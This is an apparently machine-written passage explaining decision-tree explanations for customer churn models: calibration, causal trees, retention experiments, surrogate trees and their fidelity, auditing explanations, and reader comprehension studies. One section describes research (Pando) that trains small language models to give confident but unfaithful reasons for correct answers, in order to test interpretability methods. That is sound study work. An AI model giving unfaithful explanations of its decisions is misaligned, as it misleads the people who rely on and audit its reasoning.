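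Honesty leaves less data for estimating the share in each leaf. If the phone company used 500 customers to choose the tests and the other 500 to fill the leaves, about 75 of those 500 would land in Ana's leaf. A share of 60% would have an interval from 49% to 71%, so the company could no longer be confident that most such customers leave. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) notes that honesty needs large samples and that researchers have not agreed on when to use it. It cites simulations by Dandl and colleagues in which forests without honesty did better.

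Smoothing is a cheaper remedy. It adds some imaginary customers to each leaf who leave at the overall rate of 27%. With $m$ imaginary customers, the score becomes

$$\frac{\text{number who left} + 0.27\,m}{\text{number in the leaf} + m}.$$

If $m$ is 20, Ana's score falls from 60% to 56%, while the score of the leaf with 5 customers falls from 60% to 34% and its label changes to "stays". The company can choose $m$ by checking which value gives the best predictions for customers left out of the training data.

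The company can also use those held-out customers to check calibration. Scores are calibrated if about 60% of the customers with a score of 60% actually leave, and likewise for every other score. This is easy to check in a small tree, because it has only one score per leaf.

Calibration often fails because many analysts add copies or imitations of leavers to the training data to give them more weight in the model. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications*, Gaddamwar (2026) does this with a public dataset of 7,043 phone customers, raising the share of leavers in the training data from 26.5% to 50%. Gaddamwar warns that the resulting probabilities are too high, although they still rank customers correctly, and recommends recalibrating them against held-out outcomes.

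If the phone company balanced its data this way and the tests stayed the same, Ana's score would rise from 60% to about 80%, even though her path would be identical. Gaddamwar's scheme treats anything above 70% as high risk, so she would move from the medium tier to the high one.

### Which group Ana belongs to

Even a perfectly calibrated score may not be the right number for Ana. If the company gave every customer a score of 27%, its scores would be calibrated but wouldn't distinguish one customer from another. The tree's scores are more informative because its groups are narrower, but grouping customers differently could give Ana a different score.

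Suppose 50 of the 150 past customers in Ana's leaf lived in an area where a competitor had just launched, and 45 of those 50 left, as did 45 of the other 100. If Ana lives outside that area, 45% of the customers most like her left, and her label becomes "stays". Taking her age or phone model into account might change the figure again. All these shares can be accurate at once, like Ben's 80% and 66% in the two equivalent trees.

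Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify how reliable the statistics must be. The interval for the group of 100 runs from 35% to 55%, so its data are compatible with either label. If the company kept adding features, it would eventually reach a group containing only Ana, whose outcome it does not yet know. Pruning also balances narrowness against reliability, but it uses the balance that works best across all customers, which may be a poor one for Ana.

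Collecting more features helps only up to a point. Mismar and colleagues had about 800 features for tens of millions of prepaid customers and still say it can be nearly impossible to record everything that would explain why people leave. Ana might be about to move abroad, which no billing record would show.

### Cut-offs that mark nothing in the world

A cut-off on the path also may not mark a real change in the customer's risk. CART put the cut-off for tenure at 11.5 months because that separated the training cases best, and some cut-off will always separate them best, even if nothing happens to customers after a year. If the risk of leaving falls gradually, customers with 11 and 12 months' tenure have almost the same risk, although the tree predicts 60% for the first and 20% for the second. If the company gives a loyalty discount after a year, the sharp drop could be real. An analyst can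 check by calculating the share of customers who left for each month of tenure around the cut-off.

The problem is worse when the real pattern involves two features together. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give the example of two classes separated by the diagonal line $y = x$. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only draw horizontal and vertical boundaries, so it approximates the line with a staircase. They say this "shatters" a simple idea into many rules that are no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network.

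Suppose phone customers leave exactly when their support calls outnumber their months as customers. The path for someone with 7 calls and 5 months' tenure might require more than 5.5 calls and a tenure between 3.5 and 5.5 months. These thresholds have no significance in themselves. The tree approximates the diagonal line where calls equal months with a staircase, and the thresholds are the edges of one step.

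More steps make the tree more accurate and its paths less informative. If both features are spread evenly over the same range, a tree with $L$ leaves can form a staircase that mislabels $1/(2L)$ of the cases. An error rate of 5% takes 10 leaves, and 1% takes 50. An analyst who suspects such a pattern could add "calls per month" as a feature, and a single test would then replace the staircase. Sheh and Monteath argue that explanations will be forced if the model cannot express the real pattern, even when its predictions are good enough.

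### Why a condition is not a cause

The contract test doesn't have this problem, because an annual contract is a real thing with a clear boundary. In the phone company's records, 10% of annual customers left, compared with 44% of month-to-month customers. But people choose their contracts, and those who choose annual ones may already intend to stay, so the difference doesn't show that moving Ana to an annual contract would make her more likely to stay.

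The records could have come about like this:

| | Annual contract | Month-to-month |
|---|---|---|
| Had already decided to stay | 400 customers, none left | 60 customers, none left |
| Undecided | 100 customers, 50 left | 440 customers, 220 left |

Undecided customers leave half the time on either contract, so the contract has no effect. It predicts leaving only because people choose a contract according to what they already intend. Alternatively, everyone might have the same intentions, and the annual contract might keep people by charging them for leaving early. Both explanations produce the same totals, so CART would choose the same contract test in either case, and the test would predict equally well. A manager could not tell from Ana's path which explanation is true.

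Churn researchers sometimes treat associations as causes even though they know the difference. In Gaddamwar's dataset, 42.7% of month-to-month customers left, compared with 11.3% of those on one-year contracts and 2.8% of those on two-year contracts. Gaddamwar calls managing contract terms the single most powerful intervention, but also says that the study's feature scores show associations, not causes. The study did not test what happens when customers change contracts, so it doesn't establish that managing contract terms would reduce churn.

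The same study found that 45.3% of customers who paid by electronic check left, compared with 15.2% of those who paid automatically by credit card. It suggests paying people to switch to automatic payment. *CARRE* (2026), a system that names a likely reason for each customer's risk and recommends an action, uses electronic checks as a sign of "payment friction" but is more careful about causation. It states that this label does not establish that the payment method causes anyone to leave, and that its rules for assigning reasons are not causal diagnoses.

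Something that causes churn in general may also be irrelevant to a particular customer. Ascarza and colleagues give the example of a model in which extra charges for heavy use are an important predictor of churn. A customer who has never paid such a charge can still be at high risk, but for some other reason. A path partly avoids this error because every condition on it is true of the customer, but a condition can be true of Ana without being her reason for leaving.

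### What happened when companies acted on predicted risk

A company could send an offer to the customers with the highest scores without knowing what causes customers to leave. This assumes that the customers most likely to leave are also the ones the offer is most likely to keep.

The assumption can easily fail. Suppose a discount had these effects on the phone company's customers:

| Leaf | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | Customers kept per 100 offers |
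|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Ana's | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Month-to-month, few calls, long tenure | 20% | 22% | −2 |
| Annual contract | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Ben's score is higher, but an offer to someone in Ana's leaf would do more than seven times as much good as one to someone in Ben's. After calling 4 times, many customers may be too annoyed to stay at any price.

Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested the assumption with two field experiments. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*, a North American membership organization added a gift to its renewal letter for some members, and a wireless company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up. Both experiments had comparison groups that did not get the offer. Ascarza used random forests to estimate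 from each customer's history how much the offer would change their chance of leaving.

Choosing customers by their estimated response lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with choosing them by risk. In some cases, targeting the riskiest customers increased churn. Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”* that these comparisons are simulations based on the experimental data, so the companies did not run rival campaigns. Random assignment makes such simulations credible because, for any targeting rule, a researcher can take the customers it would have selected and compare those who happened to get the offer with those who did not.

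Retention campaigns can make customers more likely to leave. *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports an experiment that encouraged customers to switch to cheaper plans. Over the next three months, 10% of those customers left, compared with 6% of the control group. The paper found evidence that the campaign raised churn by weakening customers' inertia and by drawing potential leavers' attention to their past usage.

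*Segment Discovery* (Li, Singh and colleagues, 2024) later found a similar pattern at a company that sent a message about its services to customers with a low predicted chance of staying. In a randomized experiment, the message tended to drive these customers away and had almost no effect on those with a high predicted chance. The paper's alternative rule would contact only 6.5% of customers. Its estimated relative improvement in retention over the old rule was 2.35% by one method and 0.65% by another, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

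Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found the same problem outside business, in an experiment on reminding more than 53,000 college students to renew their financial aid. Targeting the students least likely to apply worked very poorly. The reminders worked best for students with a middling chance of applying, who needed only a little encouragement.

However, customers at high risk of leaving can respond to a call. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a phone company called a random subset of the customers it thought likely to leave, and being on the call list reduced their churn by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%. This result does not show whether other customers would have responded more.

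*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) makes the broadest comparison, reanalyzing five randomized trials on poverty, job training, class sizes and two medical treatments. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but the benefits varied widely among people with the same risk. Targeting by benefit was much better when the researchers simulated accurate estimates by giving the model part of the outcomes in advance. The information actually available in most of the trials did not allow such accuracy. A high score is therefore an unreliable guide to who will benefit from an offer, but a company with little experimental data may not have a better one.

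### Trees that estimate the effect of an offer

A company that has run an experiment can build a different kind of tree from it. A causal tree chooses its tests to separate customers who respond differently to a treatment, such as a discount. Its leaves hold estimated effects in place of shares who left. For customers with features $x$, the quantity of interest is

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,\big],$$

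where $Y(1)$ is a customer's outcome with the offer and $Y(0)$ the same customer's outcome without it. Nobody ever observes both. Within a leaf, the tree therefore compares the average outcome of the customers who got the offer with that of the customers who did not. If the company assigned the offer at random, the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, including what they intended to do.

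Estimating how much a discount helps keep customers like Ana takes far more data than predicting who will leave. Suppose a trial includes 150 customers who meet Ana's conditions, and half get the discount. If 45 of the 75 customers without the discount leave, compared with 34 of the 75 with it, the estimated benefit is about 15 points. But the 95% interval runs from 1 point of harm to about 30 points of benefit. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 750 customers from this leaf in each group.

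Picking the tests and estimating the effects from the same customers would exaggerate the differences between leaves, so Athey and Imbens combined causal trees with honest estimation, which uses separate customers for the two steps. But *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning and Its Implications* (2022) proves that shallow causal trees, even honest ones, can be inconsistent for some customers, so their estimates need not approach the truth however much data the company collects. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) attributes such failures to the greedy search itself. An effect estimated from one leaf of a single causal tree therefore deserves more caution than an average over the whole experiment.

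An ordinary tree can even choose better targets than a tree built to estimate an advertisement's effect. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) compared the two on data from a randomized advertising experiment. The ordinary tree, which predicted only who would buy, was better at finding the people on whom the advertisement worked best, because the features that predicted buying also predicted the advertisement's effect, and buying is easier to estimate. This match was lucky, and the company could confirm it only because it had run the experiment.

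A path through a causal tree can be misread too. It may show that the discount works for month-to-month customers with a tenure under 12 months. But the company assigned only the discount at random, not tenure, so the path identifies which customers respond without explaining why they do.

To learn whether annual contracts keep people, the company could offer a random group of month-to-month customers an incentive to switch, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. This would measure the effect of the offer, including any effect of the incentive itself. Comparing the customers who accepted with those who refused would bring back the original problem, because those who accepted might have stayed anyway. Ascarza and colleagues describe an earlier study in which customers who turned down a retention offer later left at a higher rate than average. The data could not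 show whether the offer had prompted them to reconsider or had simply separated satisfied customers from dissatisfied ones.

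## Trees that imitate another model

All the paths so far come from the tree that makes the prediction. A company may prefer to use a forest, a boosted model or a neural network, because these are often more accurate. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives an example from a survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 features. A single tree explained 28% of the variation in household income among people left out of the training data, and 500 boosted trees explained 55%. But writing out the boosted model's paths would take 32,000 sentences.

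Suppose the phone company switches to a neural network but still wants to show customers a path. It trains a surrogate tree on the same 1,000 records, replacing each customer's actual outcome with the network's label. If the surrogate has the same three tests as the old tree, Ana's path is unchanged, and it still guarantees the surrogate's label for everyone who meets its conditions. How well the path explains the network's label depends on how closely the two models agree.

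### Fidelity and what its average hides

The usual measure of this agreement is fidelity, the share of cases to which the two models give the same label. For a network $f$, a surrogate tree $T$ and a set of customers $X$, it is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of } x \in X \text{ with } T(x) = f(x)}{\text{number of customers in } X}.$$

A fidelity of 95% means that 1 customer in 20 gets a path to a label the network did not give them. The average doesn't show which customers these are. They could be concentrated in one leaf, as in this invented case:

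| Surrogate's leaf | Customers | Network agrees | Fidelity in the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual contract | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Month-to-month, at least 4 calls (Ben) | 100 | 96 | 96% |
| Month-to-month, under 4 calls, under 12 months (Ana) | 150 | 114 | 76% |
| Month-to-month, under 4 calls, 12 months or more | 250 | 240 | 96% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The network labels 76% of the customers in Ana's leaf "leaves", so the tree's label differs from the network's for almost a quarter of them. State and colleagues define fidelity for each leaf in this way, and a company could print the figure beside each path. It should not present the figure as a score, however, because 60% of the customers in the leaf actually left.

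Even a useless tree can have high average fidelity. If the network labeled only 5% of customers "leaves", a tree with no tests that always predicted "stays" would have a fidelity of 95%, but it would disagree with the network on every customer labeled "leaves".

The company can find the customers with the wrong label by running both models on each record, and withhold the path whenever the models disagree. This doesn't restore the guarantee for the other customers. Even if the network also labels Ana "leaves", her path is not a sufficient reason for that label, because the network gave the label "stays" to 36 past customers who met all three of her conditions.

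All of a surrogate's paths are sufficient reasons for the network only if the two models agree on every possible customer, because every customer follows some path. Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Evidential Clustering*, prove a general version of this condition and note that researchers typically assess it by measuring agreement on data. Such a measurement can't establish the condition. If the models disagreed on 1% of all customers, a random test sample of 300 would still show no disagreements about 5% of the time.

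### Learning a tree from a network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, an early and influential method for building a surrogate of a whole model. An ordinary tree has less data for choosing its tests as it grows deeper. TREPAN makes up the shortage by generating artificial records that meet the conditions on the path so far and having the network label them, which is possible because a network can label any record, including an invented one. In the paper's experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 records to choose each test. To add a test below Ana's leaf, it would add at least 850 artificial customers to the 150 real ones.

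It draws each feature separately from the values in the training data, subject only to the conditions the record has to meet. Some artificial customers will therefore be impossible, such as one with 5 months' tenure and 60 monthly bills, and the tree may use some of its tests to imitate the network's predictions for them.

TREPAN also chooses which leaf to divide next. It gives each leaf the priority

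$$\text{share of cases reaching the leaf} \times (1 - \text{fidelity in the leaf}),$$

which is the leaf's contribution to the total disagreement. In the phone company's surrogate, Ana's leaf has a priority of 0.15 × 0.24 = 0.036, and the next highest is 0.010, so TREPAN would work on Ana's leaf first.

Its tests can combine several conditions, for example "at least 2 of these 3: month-to-month, at least 4 calls, under 12 months". Ana passes this test by meeting two conditions and Ben by meeting all three. Such tests keep the tree small, but the path no longer gives a simple box.

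Craven and Shavlik tried the method on four tasks, with at most 15 tests per tree, and measured the results on cases left out of training.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a C4.5 tree | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
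| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoter task, the tree's path led to a different label from the network's in 1 case in 7. The tree agreed with the correct answers more often than with the network on this task, so a tree's accuracy does not measure its fidelity, or how often it agrees with the network. The surrogate trees were more accurate than trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data, and the difference was statistically significant on every task except promoters.

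Surrogates can also be unstable, as the six-layer trees in *Approximation Trees* were. If the company retrained only the surrogate, it might give Ben a different reason, even though the network that labeled him had not changed.

### A tree for one customer

A small tree may be able to imitate a complicated model near one customer even if it can't do so everywhere. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a method called LORE. To explain Ana's label, LORE starts with many copies of her record, then mixes and alters their features over ten rounds, keeping the records most like hers. It does this twice, once favoring records that the complicated model gives the same label as Ana's and once favoring records that it gives the opposite label, for about 1,000 records in all. It then trains a tree on them. Ana's path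 through this tree is the explanation. The paths to the other label with the fewest conditions that her record fails suggest what could change her label.

In tests on a reoffending dataset, the local tree matched the deciding model's label for the person being explained 94% of the time, compared with 90% for a single global tree. On a German credit dataset, the figures were 92.5% and 88%. The local trees were also shallower. Agreement also varied with the deciding model. On an income dataset, it was 90% for random forests and 98.5% for support vector machines, another kind of hard-to-read classifier.

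The artificial records make a large difference. Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE's method with four simpler ones, averaging the results over the datasets and models. The middle column below gives the F1 score, which measures agreement between the two models and equals 1 when they never differ.

| Records used to train the local tree | Same label for the person explained | Agreement among records that fit the path | Suggested change gives the expected label |
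|---|---|---|---|
| LORE's | 96% | 0.96 | 59% |
| The 100 nearest real records | 92% | 0.89 | 35% |
| Nearest plus random records | 95% | 0.92 | 49% |
| The same, thinned out | 92% | 0.87 | 50% |
| The same, with labels balanced | 97% | 0.95 | 49% |

The last column is the most worrying because when LORE's tree suggested a change, the deciding model gave the expected label only 59% of the time. If the tree made the predictions itself, a change read from its leaves would be certain to produce the new label. A company should therefore run every suggested change through the deciding model before showing it to a customer, which takes almost no effort.

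LORE's explanations also vary between runs because the records are partly random. Guidotti and colleagues explained the same cases ten times and measured the overlap between rules as the number of features used in both, divided by the number used in at least one. For neural networks, the average overlap was between 0.69 and 0.83. Two five-feature rules that share four features have an overlap of 0.67.

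### Converting a forest exactly

If the model is a forest, the company can avoid all imitation errors. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, find the smallest single tree that gives every possible case the same label as a given forest. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) stresses that a faithful tree must match the forest on all combinations of feature values, not just on a sample. A path through such a tree is therefore a sufficient reason for the forest's label.

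The method works because a forest contains a finite number of thresholds. If a forest uses one threshold for contract, five for calls and nine for tenure, these thresholds divide all possible customers into 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same answer to every test in the forest, and so the same label. The program then looks for the smallest tree that separates cells with different labels. It solves the problem for small groups of neighboring cells and reuses those solutions for larger groups. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree matches the forest.

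Vidal and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, with forests of ten trees and at most three tests on each path.

| Dataset | Leaves in the whole forest | Leaves in the shallowest equivalent tree | Fewest leaves possible | Leaves after pruning the shallowest tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Reoffending | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
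| Pulsar signals | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Average of all six | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

These forests were tiny by ordinary standards, yet one became a tree with more than 2,000 leaves. But explaining one prediction only requires reading the path to one leaf. The shallowest trees had an average depth of about 9, and even the breast cancer tree was only 12 or 13 tests deep.

The last column comes from removing every test that has training cases on only one side. Some of these tests separate combinations that can't occur, such as male patients who are pregnant, while others separate combinations that could occur but are missing from the data. Average accuracy fell from 80.4% to 80.3%, but the pruned tree no longer matches the forest everywhere, so its paths lose the guarantee. Vidal and colleagues also offer a faster method that keeps the guarantee and produces trees about 20% larger than the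 smallest possible.

An exact conversion preserves the forest's labels but not its scores or computations. In one of their examples, the first test in the new tree was not the first test in any of the forest's trees. Several smallest trees with different paths may also exist, so the reason given to Ben could still depend on which one the program found.

For boosted models, *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) removes as many trees as it can without changing any prediction. On a reoffending dataset, it cut 100 trees to about 9. Each person's prediction still combines about nine paths instead of following a single one.

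### Whether to explain the model or replace it

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that companies should not use surrogates for important decisions. A surrogate that matched the original model completely could replace it. Otherwise, some explanations are wrong, and Rudin thinks that when a tenth of them are wrong, people can trust neither the explanations nor the model. This conclusion is too strong for cases where the surrogate's label differs from the original model's, since the company can detect those by running both models.

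Rudin's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a surrogate can agree with a model almost perfectly while using completely different features. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The imitation used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. She suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

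The same could happen at the phone company. Suppose the network uses the number of bills a customer has received, not tenure. For most customers, longer tenure means more bills, so a surrogate that tests tenure could match the network on all 1,000 records. But a customer who left and came back might have 5 months' tenure and 40 bills, and the two models could disagree about that customer. This objection doesn't apply to born-again trees, because they have to match the forest for unusual customers too.

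Rudin denies, as in the later reply to Breiman, that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful features, as customer records usually do. In Rudin's work on failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results and correct the data led to significant improvements. Rudin also reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

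The income survey is a counterexample for single trees, but it has far more features than most customer records, and another interpretable model might do better than one tree. State and colleagues defend surrogates more narrowly, arguing that one can stand in for another model if its fidelity is high enough. TREPAN's results support this defense by showing that a tree trained to imitate a network can be more accurate than one trained on the original data. They also support Rudin's argument, because the TREPAN tree was only 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the network on the voting data. A company that could accept that loss could use the tree itself to make decisions, and every path would then be an exact explanation.

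Rudin's advice therefore seems right for a phone company that builds its own model from ordinary customer records. Surrogates make more sense for someone who has to study a model they cannot replace, such as one bought from another firm.

### Checking explanations from outside

A customer who receives a surrogate's path can't run the network to check it. The company controls the model and the explanations, so it could choose a surrogate that makes its decisions look fair. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether outsiders could detect bad explanations by pooling what many customers received. Their auditor sees only a random sample of customers, with the model's label and the explanation for each.

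A local explanation can be treated as a region around the customer and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model inside that region. A surrogate's path fits this description, with its box as the region and a single label as the rule. The explanation's local loss is the share of customers in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. Ana's path in the phone company's surrogate has a local loss of 24%.

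Averaging these losses would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore set a limit $\gamma$ and measure the share of customers whose local loss reaches it:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr_x\big[\text{local loss at } x \ge \gamma\big].$$

With a limit of 10%, only Ana's leaf fails, so $L_\gamma$ is 15%. This is more informative than the surrogate's overall disagreement of 5%.

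They prove that, in the worst case, the number of customers the auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of customers in the smallest region. This is because an auditor can only check an explanation against other customers in its region. The proof uses boxes with a constant label, which is exactly the form of a tree path. If the auditor has too few customers, the estimate will be inaccurate at least a third of the time for some models and explanations. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 150 customers in Ana's box. For a box that holds one customer in a million, the auditor would need a sample of 150 million to find as many.

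Regions that small are common when there are many features. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the middle one has a different label from the other two. Any explanation with a straight boundary near a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

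Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors, a method that also gives a box and a label, can produce auditable explanations for tables with few features. The same should hold for a shallow surrogate tree whose leaves each contain many customers. They think an auditor needs more access to the model in other settings. Passing an audit would show only that the labels match inside each region, so a surrogate that uses the wrong features could still pass.

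### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Fidelity is one of many ways to measure how well an explanation reflects a model. Shanklin and colleagues studied eight others, all for explanations that score features or pick out the important ones. They found that each measure consists of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results.

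The eight measures fall into three groups. Like the pair of measures described earlier, two of the groups test whether the output falls without the chosen features or stays high without the others. The third tests whether a feature's score predicts how much the model's output changes. Shanklin and colleagues argue that each measure tests a different claim, rather than measuring the same quantity more or less well. A list of important features does not specify whether the prediction depends on them or whether they are enough to support it.

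They did not study trees, but a surrogate's path has the same ambiguity. Ben's path has two conditions, a month-to-month contract and at least 4 calls. As a claim that these conditions are enough for the label "leaves", the path is mostly accurate, because the network gives that label to 96% of the customers who meet them. As a claim that Ben's label depends on his calls, it may be wrong, since with 1 call he would be in Ana's leaf, where the network also labels most customers "leaves".

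Their main case is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons to give rejected loan applicants. It uses a form of Shapley values and reports the factors with the largest contributions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the credit-use figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

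Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors would appear to have no effect.

### Models with a known rule

Researchers usually don't know what rule a model has learned, so they can't easily test whether an explanation names the right features. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing decision trees and training language models to follow them. Each of their 720 small models reads a case with ten fields and answers yes or no, for example on whether to buy a certain car. The hidden tree uses one to four of the fields.

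A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third, the unfaithful models, learned to give a confident reason based on a different rule that shares no fields with the true one. The rest learned only to answer. An unfaithful model can give the right label and a wrong reason every time, so checking its labels would not reveal that its reasons are wrong.

Zhong and colleagues tested each method for interpreting the hidden-tree model by giving the method's output to another language model, along with ten cases and the hidden-tree model's answers to them. This second model had to work out the rule, and a third then applied it to 90 new cases. The table shows how often the third model's predictions matched the hidden-tree model's answers.

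| Information besides the ten answers | No explanations | Faithful explanations | Unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Faithful explanations raised accuracy by almost 9 percentage points, more than any other information. Unfaithful ones lowered it by about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. They had a larger effect on how well the fields in the true rule were identified. The score for this, where 100 means naming exactly those fields, fell from 64 without explanations to 56 with unfaithful ones.

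Gradient attribution and relevance patching, two methods that use the model's internals, helped whether or not the model's explanations were faithful. Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the answer is to each field, and relevance patching is a refinement of it. Circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of the model's computation, did not reliably help, and neither did several other methods. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores from most of the unsuccessful methods they analyzed depended mainly on the field being scored, not on whether the rule used it.

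Recovering the whole rule was much harder than finding its fields. When the tree had one field, most methods predicted more than 94% of the answers. When it had four, no method predicted more than 61%, although relevance patching was still much better at finding the right fields than using the ten answers alone. The models were small and the rules artificial, and Zhong and colleagues expect real audits to be harder.

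One of the comparison methods was close to a surrogate tree. It searched for small trees that fit the ten answers and had them vote on each new case, without using the model's internals or its explanations. It scored between 76% and 79% in all three settings, about the same as gradient attribution. But it had an advantage because it correctly assumed that the hidden rule was a tree, which a company imitating a neural network can't assume.

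## What people understand from a path, and what the law requires

Even if a company shows Ana exactly which tests its program ran, she may draw the wrong conclusion from them. Most studies of how people read decision trees have tested whether readers can find the right label, which is only part of understanding an explanation.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared trees with written rules and with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions so that exactly one entry fits each case. People using tables answered more accurately, faster and with more confidence than people using trees or rules. The participants were business students with no experience of any of these formats (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016, *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*). They classified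 cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. Only the first task can be done by reading a single path, so the result mostly concerns whole models.

### Following a path is the easy part

Piltaver and colleagues separated these skills more carefully. They gave people small trees, with 3 to 11 leaves, that sorted animals into classes such as birds and mammals. Sixty-nine people did the first task, and 52 finished the survey: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other computer specialists.

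| Task | What the reader needs | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | one path | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Check a statement about a class | often more than one path | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find what would put the animal in another class | the path to another leaf, compared with the animal's record | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Find an unusual property of a class, such as a bird that cannot fly | a large part of the tree | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

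The third task took longer partly because it needed more mouse clicks. For each feature, people had to decide whether it must change, must stay the same or did not matter, which is close to finding a contrastive explanation. The experts were right 96% of the time and the students 83%. On the last task, the experts were right 89% of the time and the students 64%. Nearly everyone could follow a path, but students were much worse at working out what the rest of the tree implied.

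The researchers also varied the trees to find out what made them harder to read. The depth of the deepest leaf a reader needed to answer the question mattered most. In the classification task, a deeper leaf significantly slowed people down in 13 of 18 comparisons and made the question seem harder to them in 16, but it did not make their answers less accurate. Adding leaves elsewhere in the tree had a weaker effect. Splitting tests into three or four branches instead of two slowed people down only on harder questions.

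When people rated whole trees instead, their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves (1 would be perfect), 0.57 with depth and only 0.17 with the number of branches per test. This supports the earlier distinction between local and global explanations, because the size of the tree matters much more to someone reading all of it than to someone reading one path. The trees had at most seven levels, though, so the study cannot show how people would cope with a path of 40 tests.

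People took longer and made more mistakes when they had to check a negated statement, and this effect was larger than that of depth, leaves or branches. A path that rules out card and bank transfer may therefore be harder to use than one that names the customer's payment method. People also strongly preferred a diagram of a tree to a plain-text version, and meaningful feature names to meaningless ones. These preferences were about trees, not single paths, so they don't show that Ana would understand a drawing of her path better than a sentence.

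Recent studies still concentrate on basic reading. *ReShap* (2026) gave 50 participants a decision tree and situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and asked which action the tree would choose, which again means following one path. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people read simplified rules about loans and fraud, and correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction in 92–100% of their answers. Finance and risk staff preferred a directional rule in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers preferred rules that award points in 72%. A format that suits the analysts who build a model may therefore not suit the staff who have to explain it.

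*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, cites a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami that favors showing people a path. The study compared answers to four questions about a decision tree: why, why not, how to, and what if. Answers to "why" produced the best understanding. A marked path is a natural answer to "why", but it does not answer the other three questions.

### Reading more into a tree than it shows

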